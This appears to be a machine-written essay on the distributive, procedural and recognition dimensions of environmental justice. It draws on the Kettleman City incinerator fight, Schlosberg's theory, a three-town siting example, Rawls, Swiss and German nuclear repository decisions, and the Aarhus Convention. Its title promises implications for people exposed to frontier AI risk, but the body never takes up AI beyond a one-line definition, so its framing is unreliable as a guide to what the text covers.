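# Distributive, procedural and recognition justice in environmental justice, and what they imply for people exposed to frontier AI risk

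## What environmental justice claims are and where the three-part theory comes from

Environmental justice is fairness in who bears environmental harms, who enjoys environmental goods, who decides about them, and whose standing others respect. *A primer on environmental justice*, a literature review from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), traces the idea to the United States in the 1980s, when people in Warren County, North Carolina, a low-income and mostly African American county, protested against the dumping of toxic waste. Scholars usually divide environmental justice into three dimensions: distributive, procedural and recognition justice. They have applied this division to energy, climate and data policy. It can also be used to sort the complaints people might make about frontier AI risk, meaning the chance of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI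 systems through misuse, accident or loss of control.

### The Kettleman City incinerator

Kettleman City is a farmworker town in Kings County, in California's Central Valley. It had 1,242 residents at the 2020 census, more than 97 per cent of them Hispanic or Latino, according to a civil rights review for the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control, DTSC (2023). A landfill about three and a half miles away has held hazardous waste since 1975. Chemical Waste Management, a subsidiary of Waste Management, has owned it since 1979, and it is one of two hazardous waste landfills operating in California. For years, many residents did not know it was there. Arata (2016), in *Making Public Participation Meaningful*, interviewed residents who first heard of it in the late 1980s, when a Greenpeace organiser went door to door.

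In December 1987 the company applied to add an incinerator. Three years earlier a consulting firm, Cerrell Associates, had advised the California Waste Management Board on where such plants would meet the least political resistance. The firm recommended poor rural places with fewer than 25,000 people, little formal education, and jobs in farming or resource extraction. Kettleman City closely fits that description, but the board denied using the report to choose the site, so the match is only suggestive.

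The town is unincorporated, so it has no council of its own. The planning commission and the elected supervisors of Kings County decide what goes on the land around it. As Arata explains, state law lets a county tax a facility of this kind at up to a tenth of its revenue, and in Kings County that money goes into the general fund. The commission and supervisors met in Hanford, about 35 miles away, where some 200 opponents turned up in 1990. The county did not provide Spanish versions of the meeting notices, the hearing testimony or even a summary of the environmental impact report. The commission approved the incinerator in December 1990, and the supervisors upheld the approval in January 1991.

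By then residents had formed a group, El Pueblo para el Aire y Agua Limpio (People for Clean Air and Water), and in February 1991 they brought a civil rights suit charging that the company made a practice of putting toxic waste sites in poor communities of colour. Campaigners at Greenpeace put the African American share of the population around the company's three other incinerators at 72, 73 and 40 per cent, in a statement that Green Left published as *US civil rights suit over toxic incinerator* (1991).

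A separate case under the California Environmental Quality Act undid the permit. The Act requires officials to study a project's environmental effects and inform the public about them before approving it. On 30 December 1991 Judge Jeffrey Gunther ordered the county to set its approval aside. Most of his ruling, printed in Environmental Law Reporter's *El Pueblo Para el Aire y Agua Limpio v. County of Kings* (1992), concerns bad analysis. The region's air already exceeded federal and state limits for ozone and particulates. The county had reasoned that the incinerator's emissions could not matter because they would add only about 0.25 per cent to the region's total. Gunther followed an appeal court in rejecting this kind of argument, which would make new sources easier to approve as the air got dirtier. He also faulted the county's analysis of crop damage and of alternatives to the project.

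He found that almost 40 per cent of the town's residents spoke only Spanish, that residents had shown a strong and continuous interest in taking part, and that the lack of translation had "effectively precluded" their meaningful involvement. He rejected the claim that the prospect of tax revenue had biased the supervisors. The Center for Public Integrity's *The decades long fight in a community treated as a dumping ground* recounts that residents learned in 1993 that the company would not build the incinerator. The landfill was still running in January 2026 on a continuation of a permit that expired in 2013, with a final decision due later in the year, according to CalMatters' *Residents of a polluted California town pinned hopes on new state rules* (2026).

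### Who bears the burden, who decides, whose standing counts

Part of the residents' complaint was distributive. Distributive justice is fairness in how a society shares benefits, burdens and risks. Here the waste came from all over the state and the tax would have gone to the whole county, but the smoke would have come out a few miles from one small town. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Draft Environmental Justice Analysis for the Kettleman Hills Facility Proposed TSCA Permit* (2019) reports that the town also has poor regional air, heavy truck traffic and drinking water with arsenic above the state limit. In the company's favor, it also reports that a study done at the agency's request found no evidence that PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, were leaving the landfill at levels that would harm people nearby. The distributive complaint can rest on accumulated risk and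 on the question of why one community should host so much of other communities' waste. It should not rest on the claim that the landfill has made people ill, which nobody has established.

Residents also objected to how the county reached its decision. Procedural justice is fairness in decision-making, which includes whom the decision-makers inform, whom they hear, and who can influence or contest the result. People who cannot read the notice of a hearing, or follow what anyone says there, cannot really take part in it. Gunther upheld this complaint in his remarks on translation.

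Another grievance is harder to prove. Maricela Mares-Alatorre, whose parents helped to lead the fight against the incinerator, asked the Center for Public Integrity: "Why is our area fit for everybody else's trash?" Her question is about recognition as well as the amount of waste. Recognition here means being treated as someone whose standing, way of life and knowledge deserve respect, and misrecognition is the denial of that treatment. No court found that Kings County held its Spanish-speaking residents in contempt, but misrecognition may not require contempt. An official can leave a report untranslated to save money or out of habit and still run a process in which it makes no difference whether those residents understand what is about to happen to them. That omission supports both a procedural complaint, that it kept residents out, and a recognition complaint, that it treated them as people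 who did not need to be let in. Any defence of the three-part theory has to address whether these are two wrongs or one wrong with two names.

Official definitions have tended to leave out recognition. In its 2019 analysis, the U.S. EPA defined environmental justice as "fair treatment and meaningful involvement" for everyone regardless of race, colour, national origin or income. This definition covers distribution and procedure but doesn't mention recognition separately, though one could read it into either phrase.

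### Schlosberg's argument from the movements

In *Reconceiving Environmental Justice* (2004), the political theorist David Schlosberg argued that most theorists had treated environmental justice as a matter of distribution alone, while the movements that used the phrase were asking for much more. He cites Nicholas Low and Brendan Gleeson, who had placed the distribution of environmental quality at the core of the concept, and Andrew Dobson, who held that all justice is distributive. Schlosberg read what protesting groups had written to see what they were objecting to.

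Schlosberg began with the protests against the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) around the turn of the century. Distribution was the most prominent theme. Campaigners accused the WTO of concentrating wealth in a few hands, and the IMF of serving rich countries and Wall Street at the expense of workers, women and the environment. More than 1,120 organisations from 87 countries also signed a statement condemning the WTO's procedures as "undemocratic, untransparent and non-accountable". At the 1999 meeting in Seattle, Guyana's foreign minister complained that wealthier countries had "virtually hijacked" the negotiations. Peoples Global Action, which Schlosberg describes as an Indian group, accused the WTO of destroying traditional farming knowledge and cultural diversity, a complaint distinct from those about distribution and procedure.

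The indigenous campaigns gave him his clearest evidence on recognition. The U'wa, a people in Colombia, were resisting Occidental Petroleum's plan to drill for oil on their ancestral territory. They described the environmental damage as an attack on their culture, which they said the plan was meant to "subdue". (Occidental announced in May 2002 that it would give up its claim on the land.) COICA, a federation of indigenous organisations from across the Amazon basin, addressed its demands to environmental groups as well as governments. It insisted that both had to acknowledge that people lived in the forest. A conservationist who pictures the Amazon as empty wilderness may oppose the same oil company as the people who live there and still overlook them. COICA wanted environmental groups to accept indigenous organisations as legitimate and equal partners.

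Schlosberg's theory draws on two political philosophers, Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser. Young criticized theories of distribution for focusing on how to divide goods while seldom examining the social and institutional conditions that keep giving some groups less. Fraser argued that justice requires both fair distribution and recognition, which she treated as a matter of people's social status more than of their feelings. Schlosberg also followed her in adding political participation.

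Schlosberg pictured distribution, procedure and recognition as three overlapping circles of concern. They overlap because each kind of injustice makes the others more likely. People whom officials do not respect are often not heard when decisions are made, and so tend to end up living near landfills. He still treated the three as distinct, because a remedy for one need not fix another. For example, a government can compensate a community for pollution without asking its opinion. Three years later he developed the argument at book length and extended it from justice among people to justice towards the natural world.

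Schlosberg shows that all three kinds of demand exist, and that the groups making them did not regard participation and recognition as secondary to a claim about money. But he chose a handful of prominent campaigns and read mostly what their organisers had published, so he cannot say how common each kind of demand is, or whether ordinary members of these movements would have put things the same way. He also reports that he could not find any indigenous group's call for participation that was distinct from its call for recognition. He takes this as a sign that the dimensions are closely linked, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that there are fewer than three.

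### From what people demand to what justice requires

A more basic problem with deriving principles of justice from movements' demands is that demanding something does not make it just. If theorists took every demand at face value, an industry lobby could change the theory of justice by running a good campaign.

Anyone who infers what justice requires from an affected community's demands has to decide whose demands to count when the community is divided, as it was in Kettleman City. When Waste Management sought permission to expand the landfill there in 2009, thousands of supporters came to the hearings, many in green T-shirts they had been given. Arata counted 66 recorded speakers in favour at one hearing and 31 against. The town's elected services district, which ran its water wells, had opposed any expansion in 1985 but was strongly in favour by 2013. In between, the county had required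 the company to pay off the district's debt, an estimated $552,300, as a condition of the expansion. No board member has given this as the reason for the change, and some residents may simply have valued the jobs and the money.

Low and Gleeson feared that if each culture's idea of justice counted as true for that culture, the word "justice" would lose its meaning. The geographer David Harvey thought that local struggles produced contradictory ideas of justice, and that the movement would fail unless it replaced them with a single universal one. Schlosberg answered them with a phrase from the early twentieth-century writer Mary Parker Follett, "unity without uniformity", meaning that groups with different grievances can listen to one another and march together without adopting one definition of justice. This seems right about how a coalition holds together, but it doesn't help when two demands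 conflict and only one can be met.

The better reply is to treat the demands as evidence rather than proof. People affected by a decision may notice a wrong that theorists have no word for, and a theory that cannot describe their complaint has probably missed something. Showing that the complaint is sound takes a further argument, which an example can provide. Suppose Kings County had been right that the incinerator's emissions would harm nobody. The residents who could not read the report would still have had reason to object to how the county treated them, and that objection is hard to state in terms of shares of pollution alone.

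Schlosberg also makes the practical argument that, in the real world, distribution will never be fair while some groups lack social respect. That may well be true, but it would show only that recognition is a means to fair distribution, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he wants. Showing that misrecognition is an injustice in its own right requires the philosophical arguments of Young and Fraser, which the movements cannot supply.

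The three-part scheme has spread despite all this. The OECD review calls distributive, procedural and recognitional justice the "key conceptual pillars" of the subject, citing Schlosberg's 2004 article, though it grants that environmental justice has no universal definition. It treats fair procedure as both an end in itself and a means of correcting unfair shares, and respect for diverse values and experiences as a condition for achieving the other two. For *Navigating Environmental Justice Framework*, Brondi, Chiara and Matutini ran text-analysis software over the abstracts of 7,001 publications from between 1986 and 2023. The software sorted the vocabulary into clusters on topics such as urban pollution, energy policy and the history of social movements. The researchers themselves then matched groups of clusters to what they call the "classic justice dimensions", so the study is fairly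 good evidence that scholars now use the three-part scheme without feeling any need to defend it, but poor evidence that the literature divides naturally into three.

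## Unequal burdens and what makes them unjust

Someone who makes a distributive claim compares how much of something different groups have and argues that the pattern breaks a principle. Asking one small town to burn hazardous waste from all over California seems unfair, but the objection has to rest on more than unequal exposure to smoke, because every incinerator has to stand near somebody. Two people can call the same pattern unjust for different reasons, because they are measuring different things, comparing different groups or relying on different principles.

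### What to measure, and for whom

The OECD quotes the geographer Gordon Walker's remark that the environment is "socially differentiated and unevenly available". Researchers often start with a map of hazards, but Walker has warned against treating proximity to a hazard as exposure to it. A tall chimney can send smoke over the nearest houses and onto a town further downwind.

Equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal risk either. Shrader-Frechette (2007), in *Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice*, points out that children take in more air, water and food than adults per unit of body mass and are less able to break down toxins. She reports that for some organophosphate pesticides, the dose that kills an immature animal can be 1 per cent of the dose that kills an adult.

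Access to good things, such as parks and clean rivers, can be unequal too, and so can the effects of environmental policy. Responsibility for pollution can also be unequal, which Davoudi and Brooks (2014), in *When Does Unequal become Unfair?*, think scholars of environmental justice have neglected. In a 2003 study of Britain, Gordon Mitchell and Daniel Dorling found that the air tended to be dirtiest where the fewest people owned cars. That inequality is worse because the people who breathed the most exhaust were also producing the least of it.

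Whether a study finds an inequality can depend on which groups it compares. Kettleman City and Hanford are far apart but in the same county, so a study that compared counties would treat their residents as equally close to the landfill. Sometimes the law limits which groups researchers can compare. The OECD notes that European work on environmental justice discusses race less than American work does, and that this may partly reflect a lack of data, since France and some other countries prohibit collecting data on racial and ethnic origin.

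Whether the groups differ by race or by income also matters in US courts, because racial discrimination is illegal and economic discrimination mostly isn't. Defenders of current practice say that hazards go where land is cheap, and that minority residents suffer more only because more of them are poor. The philosopher Peter Wenz challenged this defence in his 1995 essay "Just Garbage". *Peter Wenz, "Just Garbage"* (Hettinger, 2005) sets out the essay point by point for students.

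Wenz thought the defence depended on the doctrine of double effect, which permits a normally wrongful effect if it is the unintended by-product of a justified act. The standard example is a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb and so ends the pregnancy. Wenz replied that treating cancer is permissible in itself, whereas loading hazards onto poor people is not, whatever their race. Hettinger adds that one could reject the doctrine and hold planners responsible for the results they foresee. Wenz's reply makes motive less important, but it needs a principle to explain why poor people should not bear a larger share of the hazards.

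### Three towns and one incinerator

Suppose three towns have to build a shared incinerator in one of them. It will add a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each resident of the host town and no risk anywhere else.

| Town | Residents | Share of the waste | Existing cancer risk from pollution | Expected extra cases if it hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 5% | 4 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| B | 20,000 | 35% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
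| C | 40,000 | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |

If the aim is to minimize total harm, the incinerator should go in A. Each case of cancer counts the same wherever it occurs, and building in C would cause 3.5 more cases on average. Anyone who rejects this argument has to explain what justifies the extra cases. But by the same reasoning, the next incinerator would also go in A, and so would the one after that, because the calculation leaves out the risk A's residents already bear.

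Planners add a further bias when they measure harm in money rather than in cases of illness. Wenz objected to cost-benefit analysis because a hazard lowers the value of the land around it, and cheap land has less value to lose. The analysis therefore favours siting hazards in poor places even when the health effects would be the same everywhere.

Wenz's own principle is that people who benefit from an activity should bear burdens in proportion. If each town's waste roughly measures how much it has gained from the consumption behind it, C should host. Hettinger is right that the principle needs careful wording. It has to mean that people should bear the costs of the particular activities they benefit from, not that anyone who enjoys more of anything must suffer more, since some pleasures create no hazard. Even then, the answer depends on whether one counts towns or people. C gains most as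 a town, but B gains most per resident. For every 1,000 residents, B makes 1.75 per cent of the waste, C makes 1.5 per cent and A makes 1 per cent.

To put the principle into practice, Wenz proposed a points system for locally undesirable land uses, or LULUs. A nuclear plant might earn its host 25 points, a municipal dump 5, and 100 units of low-income housing 8. Every community would have to earn some points, and richer ones would have to earn more. Wenz expected wealthy people to find ways of making less waste once they had to live beside it. But he also observed that when a hazard arrives, people who can afford to leave tend to do so, and poorer people replace them. If that happened in C, the incinerator would eventually end up among poor people anyway.

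We could also give priority to the worst off, who here are the residents of A. Building in A would raise their risk from 4 to 5 in 10,000, while building in B or C would leave it unchanged. This principle rules out A but not B or C. If we break the tie by choosing the site that would result in fewer cases, we would build in B.

The best-known principle of this type is John Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Derek Bell argued in 2004 that Rawls's theory could be extended to environmental hazards, and Myšička's *Environmental Justice and Rawlsian Social Contract Theory* also uses a social contract to construct principles of environmental justice for a liberal society. Any such extension has to settle whether health risks and money are counted together or separately. If they are counted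 together, A could host the incinerator after all, provided it brought in enough revenue to leave A's residents better off overall. The verdict for B holds only if cancer risk is counted separately.

Judging by equality leads to a similar but less definite answer. A's risk is already 3 in 10,000 higher than the other towns'. The gap between the most and least exposed towns would grow to 4 in 10,000 if A hosted and stay at 3 if B or C did. But McShane points out in a review of Shrader-Frechette's book *Environmental Justice* (2002) that equality of risk is a poor goal on its own, because a government could achieve it by polluting everyone more. Bringing B and C up to A's level would cause 18 extra cases on average and help no one in A.

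Shrader-Frechette's "principle of prima facie political equality" is less crude than that. It presumes equal treatment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from it, which in this example would be anyone who wanted to build in A. Equal treatment in her sense can still mean different shares, since people may have stronger or weaker claims because of merit, special need, compensation owed to them, or society's interest in rewarding certain conduct. McShane complains that the book never states the principle clearly. The principle also leaves open which reasons would justify a departure.

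A guaranteed minimum limits how badly off anyone may be, rather than how people compare. Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, defends one for a world in which some people have less than they need for a decent life while others have far more than enough. For pollution, the equivalent is a ceiling on risk. With a ceiling of 3 in 10,000, B and C can host the incinerator but A can't, and the authorities owe A's residents a clean-up wherever the incinerator goes. With a ceiling of 1.5 in 10,000, no town can host it, and the region has to find another way to deal with its waste.

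So A is the right site only if the total is all that matters. That should worry planners, since the Cerrell report recommended small, poor places like A to California. But the case against A depends heavily on its existing pollution, which a permit hearing leaves out if it considers each new source in isolation. If A started at 1 in 10,000 like the others, the worst-off residents would face 2 in 10,000 whichever town hosted the incinerator, and the same tie-break would send it to A. Only distributing risk in proportion to benefit would still clearly favour another town.

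### An equal risk can still be too high

When residents of A say that they face four times the risk of people in B, they are making a comparative claim, because its truth depends on how B is doing. If they say that nobody should have to live with a risk of 4 in 10,000 from other people's pollution, their claim is non-comparative and would stand even if B and C did not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a major conceptual contrast in the study of justice. Peter Vallentyne, in *Distributive Justice*, lists comparative fairness as only one of several things people mean by "justice". In *Justice in General*, he observes that justice as desert can be purely non-comparative, so that it could be unjust for everyone to get more than they deserve.

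Raising B and C to A's level would remove the comparative complaint, since everyone would face the same risk, but it would extend the non-comparative complaint from 5,000 people to 65,000.

Shrader-Frechette makes a non-comparative claim when she argues that pollution violates human rights once its harm passes a threshold. She places pollution that never causes anything worse than a cough below the threshold, and pollution that causes a statistically significant increase in deaths or serious injuries above it, especially when the harm is unequally distributed. She would make the threshold stricter for children, who are less able to protect themselves, and for harms that are more severe, more probable or more immediate.

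If a violation required a statistically significant rise in illness, people in small towns would have weaker rights than people in cities because there are fewer of them to count. About two in five Americans develop cancer at some point in their lives, or roughly 2,000 people in a town the size of A, and no survey could detect an extra half a case. A ceiling on each person's estimated risk avoids this disparity, but the estimate has to come from a model of how the pollution spreads and affects the body, and both sides can dispute that model.

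Somebody also has to choose the limit on acceptable risk. It can't be zero, because an industrial society can't run without putting some people at some risk, and there is no obvious moral difference between a risk of 3 in 10,000 and one of 4 in 10,000. People who make comparative claims don't need to choose a limit, because they can compare their risk with the next town's. But the comparison gives them no grounds to object when an authority treats everybody equally badly.

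### When nobody falls ill

If the incinerator goes to A, it has about a 61 per cent chance of never giving anyone cancer. Suppose it never does, and the residents never hear about the risk, just as many people in Kettleman City lived for years without knowing about the landfill. Nobody gets ill, lies awake worrying or sells a house at a loss. Have the residents of A suffered any harm?

The legal theorist Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that exposure to a risk is a harm in itself, separate from any illness that follows. People have good reason to want a lower chance of cancer, and will give up money and convenience to get it, as they would to avoid other things that are bad for them. Stephen Perry, also a legal theorist, has denied that risk alone counts as harm. One reason to side with Perry is that a figure like 1 in 10,000 describes a population about which we know little. If we knew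 everything about each resident's body and each particle of smoke, we might be able to divide the town into a few people who were going to get cancer and many who were not, and it is hard to say what the second group has lost. Treating risk as harm could also lead to double counting, since a planner who adds up 20,000 harmful risks in B and then two cancers seems to be counting the same cancers twice.

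John Oberdiek has suggested that a risk damages autonomy by taking away options that used to be safe. The residents of A can no longer stay at home without running the risk, whether they know it or not. This explains why they might object even if nobody fell ill. But it stretches the ordinary idea of harm, and a very small risk barely reduces autonomy.

Perry's side seems to be right on the narrow argument. But a distributive complaint doesn't depend on it, because officials who choose a site can distribute only chances of cancer. If a military draft lottery gave young men from one district two tickets each and everyone else one, it would be unfair to all the men from that district, including those whose numbers never came up. Residents of A can likewise object to carrying more than their share of the risk without claiming that it has already hurt them.

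Whether risk is itself a harm matters more when people seek compensation. McShane lists, as one of the questions Shrader-Frechette's subject raises, whether people should be compensated for risks or only for actual harm. American federal courts lean towards requiring actual harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may sue to prevent the harm, but that the risk alone does not entitle them to sue for damages. On that approach, A's residents would do better to go to court before construction than after forty years without harm.

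### Whether payment makes up for the burden

Shrader-Frechette thinks radical inequality in how far people's rights are protected may be excusable if it arose naturally, if no workable alternative exists, or if there is adequate compensation. She doubts that compensation is adequate in practice. According to McShane, her cases include workers at US nuclear facilities whose wages did not rise in line with the estimated risk, and Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, where the law entitled radiation victims to only partial compensation.

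Wenz's objection would apply even to generous payments. He argued that markets should not decide who gets hazards that threaten vital interests, because that fails to give everyone's interests equal consideration. He pointed out that societies already limit the market in such cases through public schools, medical care for the poor and wartime conscription. Payment can also easily fail to help the person who bears the harm. Wenz noted that a new swimming pool is of little use to a child dying of cancer.

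The price is also a problem. Suppose the people of A are poor and would each accept $200 to take on the extra risk, while the people of C would want $1,000. Compensating everyone would cost $1 million in A and $40 million in C, so any company would choose A. A's smaller population explains only part of that difference. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the company would pay $2 million per expected cancer in A and $10 million in C. The market price of A's residents' health is therefore a fifth of the price for C's, only because A's residents need the money more.

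A good reply is that if A's residents understand the risk and would rather have the money, forbidding the deal leaves them just as poor and overrides their judgment about their own lives. Wenz's example of conscription also gives his argument too little support, since the United States has relied on paid volunteers for its armed forces since 1973. People often take dangerous jobs for higher wages, and few of us think this is unjust.

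Payment can probably answer the comparative complaint if it goes to the people who bear the risk, reflects what the risk is worth rather than how desperate they are, and leaves them free to refuse. Kings County's arrangement for the incinerator would have failed the first condition, because the tax was to go to the county as a whole. Payment also does not lower a risk that exceeds a ceiling, and residents may not see an offer as fair. A Swiss survey in the 1990s found that people were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when they were offered compensation.

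## Exclusion from decisions and what a fair procedure requires

Suppose the planners put the shared incinerator in town C because C makes most of the waste, but they decide in private and C's residents find out when the trucks arrive. The residents may have no complaint about their share of the risk, but they can still object that nobody asked them. How much weight that objection deserves depends on what a fair procedure would have involved and why anyone is owed one.

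### Where exclusion happens

The public hearing is the visible part of a siting decision, but officials can shut people out well before it and well after it.

Fairness in setting the agenda means involving people before options have been ruled out. *Justice, Democracy, and Hazardous Siting* (Hunold and Young, 1998) begins with the town of West Warren, Massachusetts, where in December 1981 a state committee declared a site "feasible and deserving" for a hazardous waste plant. An announcement like that leaves people to argue about the location, when they may have wanted to ask whether the state needed the plant at all or could make less waste.

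Residents then need timely information in a language they read, which Kings County failed to give Kettleman City. They may also need their own experts. From the 1980s until 2002, the company Nagra tried and failed to build a repository for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste under Mount Wellenberg, in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden. *Technical safety vs. public involvement* (2010), a case study of the project, reports a survey of residents on what a fair process needs. The 532 who replied, about 31 per cent of those approached, gave high ratings to early and full information, the inclusion of alternative sites, and resources for alternative expertise. Supporters and opponents of the repository hardly differed in their ratings.

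Consultation is fair only if the officials might change their minds. Officials can also exclude residents by holding the hearing too far away, dismissing what they know about the place as anecdote, or making the discussion too technical for most people to follow. The social scientist Denk, in *Exclusive public*, quotes a description of the audience for Germany's nuclear repository search as a "highly specialized expert public". *It is Laced With Faults*, a study of American Indian claims about the Yucca Mountain repository, finds that obstacles of both distribution and recognition prevented fuller participation. An open hearing does little for people who can't afford to prepare for it or whom the panel doesn't take seriously.

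The people who make the decision should be accountable to those who will live with the result, and should not stand to gain from a particular outcome. If the decision is put to a vote, the electorate can be so large that it outvotes a small town, or so small that it excludes the town's neighbours.

The authority should then publish reasons that respond to the objections. An official who has to explain in writing why she rejected an alternative site must at least look at it. Without published reasons, residents can't tell whether anyone read what they sent in, and a court has little to review.

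Finally, people need to be able to appeal to someone independent, at a price residents can afford, and early enough to affect the decision. A right to sue does little for a town that can't pay a lawyer, or that wins its case after the incinerator has been running for five years.

### Cakes, trials and bets

Meeting these demands could be a way to reach the right answer, or it could be what makes an answer right. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice that help to separate these possibilities.

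Procedural justice is perfect when there is an independent standard for a just result and a procedure sure to meet it. In Rawls's example, a group of people should share a cake equally, and the person who cuts it takes the last piece, so he cuts equal slices to get as much as he can. Procedural justice is imperfect when the standard exists but no procedure is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, yet a properly conducted trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, and the result is fair because a fair procedure produced it. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final division of money is fair, whatever it is.

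Siting is mostly a case of imperfect procedural justice. Given the ceiling of 3 in 10,000, town A is the wrong site however carefully a committee chose it, but B and C both qualify. If no other principle favors one of them, the region could draw lots. That part of the decision would be pure procedural justice, and the town that lost would have no grounds to complain about losing.

Rawls adds that a fair procedure makes the result fair only if someone actually carries it out. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility doesn't show that a distribution is fair. For the same reason, a planner can't defend a site by saying that a lottery might have picked it. The bets also have to be voluntary and made under fair conditions. A hearing may not meet that condition, even with a scrupulous chairman, if only one side has engineers and lawyers and the other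 has come straight from work.

### Better decisions and authority over one's own life

Fair procedure is valuable partly because it improves decisions. Residents know which road floods and where children play, and officials who have to listen to them will probably make fewer mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers judge a procedure largely by the outcomes it tends to produce, though giving people an adequate chance to press their claims may also matter in itself.

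The other reason is that people have authority over their own lives. If a panel of experts always found the right site, consulting residents could not improve the decision. Residents who were not consulted would still have a complaint, much as a patient would against a surgeon who performed the right operation without asking.

The comparison with surgery is limited because a patient who refuses an operation mostly affects herself, whereas a town that refuses an incinerator may send it to the next town. Three towns can't each have final authority over the same incinerator. So this second reason supports a claim to a share in the decision, but a right to refuse needs further argument.

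A third reason, which officials often have in mind, is that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. Psychologists have evidence for this, but it gives officials as much reason to make the process look fair as to make it fair.

### Hunold and Young on hazardous siting

Hunold and Young rely on both of the first two reasons. They reject utilitarian defences of siting decisions because these do not address fairness. They think distributive theories do better but are incomplete, because they cover only who gets which burdens and not how people made the decision. They argue that justice requires what they call communicative democracy.

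Their first claim is that it is prima facie unjust to impose a risk on citizens who have not taken part in the siting process. "Prima facie" means that something else could outweigh the injustice, such as an emergency that left no time to consult. Their second claim is that discussion is likely to produce the most just outcomes if it follows suitable rules about who takes part and how. One reason may be that people who have to persuade their neighbours must offer reasons that someone in the next town could accept, rather than just saying "not here".

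Young preferred the word "communicative" to the usual "deliberative" because she thought people could give reasons in ways other than calm, general argument. A mother who tells a hearing about her son's breathing gives the panel relevant information, and rules that admit only toxicology favour people with degrees.

Hunold's *Procedural and Substantive Criteria for Democratic Siting Justice* later set out more detailed conditions. The process should be socially inclusive, consult people over time and treat them as equals in making the decision. It should also consider a large area, alternative methods and the nature of the facility. A process that considered only one town would not meet these conditions, even if officials listened to the people there.

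The second claim is empirical, and critics doubt it. According to Scudder (2015), Lynn Sanders thought fair and equal deliberation was a naive goal when power is so unequal, and Ian Shapiro thought reformers should redistribute the power to decide instead of guaranteeing everyone access to the discussion. Their warning seems right, since a company with much more money than a town can usually out-argue it. It doesn't undermine Hunold and Young's first claim, but it raises the question of how much power "taking part" has to involve.

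### A voice, a vote or a veto

People who have a voice can make officials listen, but the officials may still decide against them. Those who have a vote help make the decision, though they can be outvoted, and those who have a veto can stop the project by themselves.

At Wellenberg, people's say over a proposed waste repository depended on where they lived. The government of Nidwalden invited Nagra to explore the mountain in 1985 without consulting the canton's parliament or public. Opponents campaigned for a cantonal veto and won it. *Technical safety vs. public involvement* reports that 52 per cent of the canton's voters rejected the repository in 1995, although 55.3 per cent of voters in the host municipality, Wolfenschiessen, supported it. Nagra then revised the plan so that the waste could be retrieved, work would start with an exploratory shaft, and compensation would be spread more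 widely. In 2002, 57.5 per cent of the canton's voters rejected the revised plan, while Wolfenschiessen's voters again approved it, and the project stopped. Engelberg, a resort next to Wolfenschiessen but in a different canton, had no vote either time.

In the three-town example, a right to be heard does little for A's residents if the planners care only about the total number of cancers, because the planners can listen to them and still build in A. A vote may be no better, because B and C together can outvote A by twelve to one. Giving each town a veto would protect A, but then all three might refuse, and the waste would stay where it was, next to people who may not have had a say either. A poor town might also sell its veto cheaply.

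After Wellenberg, Switzerland took the veto away from its cantons. Under a law in force since 2005, the national government and parliament decide on nuclear repositories, and voters can demand a national referendum. Removing the veto makes some sense for waste that already exists and has to go somewhere. A veto is easier to defend when the project is optional and refusing it leaves nobody else with the hazard.

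### Who counts as affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Engelberg's residents could appeal to this principle, and so could people along the roads to West Warren. By early 1982, residents of more than twenty communities supported STOP IT, partly because they feared spills on the highways.

It is hard to say who should decide which people count as affected. The canton twice overrode the people of Wolfenschiessen, which is a problem if they were the only ones affected. But if the rest of the valley was affected too, Wolfenschiessen had no right to accept on everyone's behalf, especially as it stood to receive most of the compensation. Residents of neighbouring Dallenwil felt the process had treated them unfairly. Nagra had concentrated its information and negotiations on Wolfenschiessen, and 62.9 per cent of Dallenwil's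 voters opposed the second project even though it offered Dallenwil compensation.

The political theorist Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983 that a vote can't settle the matter, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on it. Robert Goodin added in 2007 that who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided. Until the region has chosen, nobody knows whether B or C will get the smoke. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any option might affect, which for many decisions is nearly everybody.

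Germany's search for a nuclear waste repository shows how many affected people a decision process can exclude. The repository is supposed to hold high-level waste for a million years, so it could affect people who aren't yet born and can't take part in the decision. Denk points out that the law brings in people from neighbouring countries only at a later stage, and that the process leaves out communities harmed by mining the uranium, such as the Mirarr people in Australia.

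Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. That would help A, whose 5,000 residents would have more say than their numbers alone would give them, because the plant might be next door. But somebody has to measure the stakes, so part of the dispute would remain. Perhaps the best available rule is to draw the boundary according to estimated risk and let anyone left outside challenge it before an independent body.

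### Aarhus and Escazú

Two regional treaties turn some of these ideas into law. One is the Aarhus Convention, which governments signed in Denmark in 1998 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. Day explains in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* that the convention has 48 parties and sets minimum standards for access to information, public participation and access to justice.

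The convention covers most of the stages of a siting decision. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. For projects such as hazardous waste incinerators and nuclear repositories, participation has to start early, "when all options are open". The authority must take "due account" of what people tell it and publish its reasons. Members of the public can challenge the decision in court, and the process must not be "prohibitively expensive". The convention resolves the boundary problem generously by including people who are likely to be affected by the decision or have an interest in it, and it treats environmental organisations as having an interest. But the duty to take "due account" of people's views doesn't give anyone a vote or a veto.

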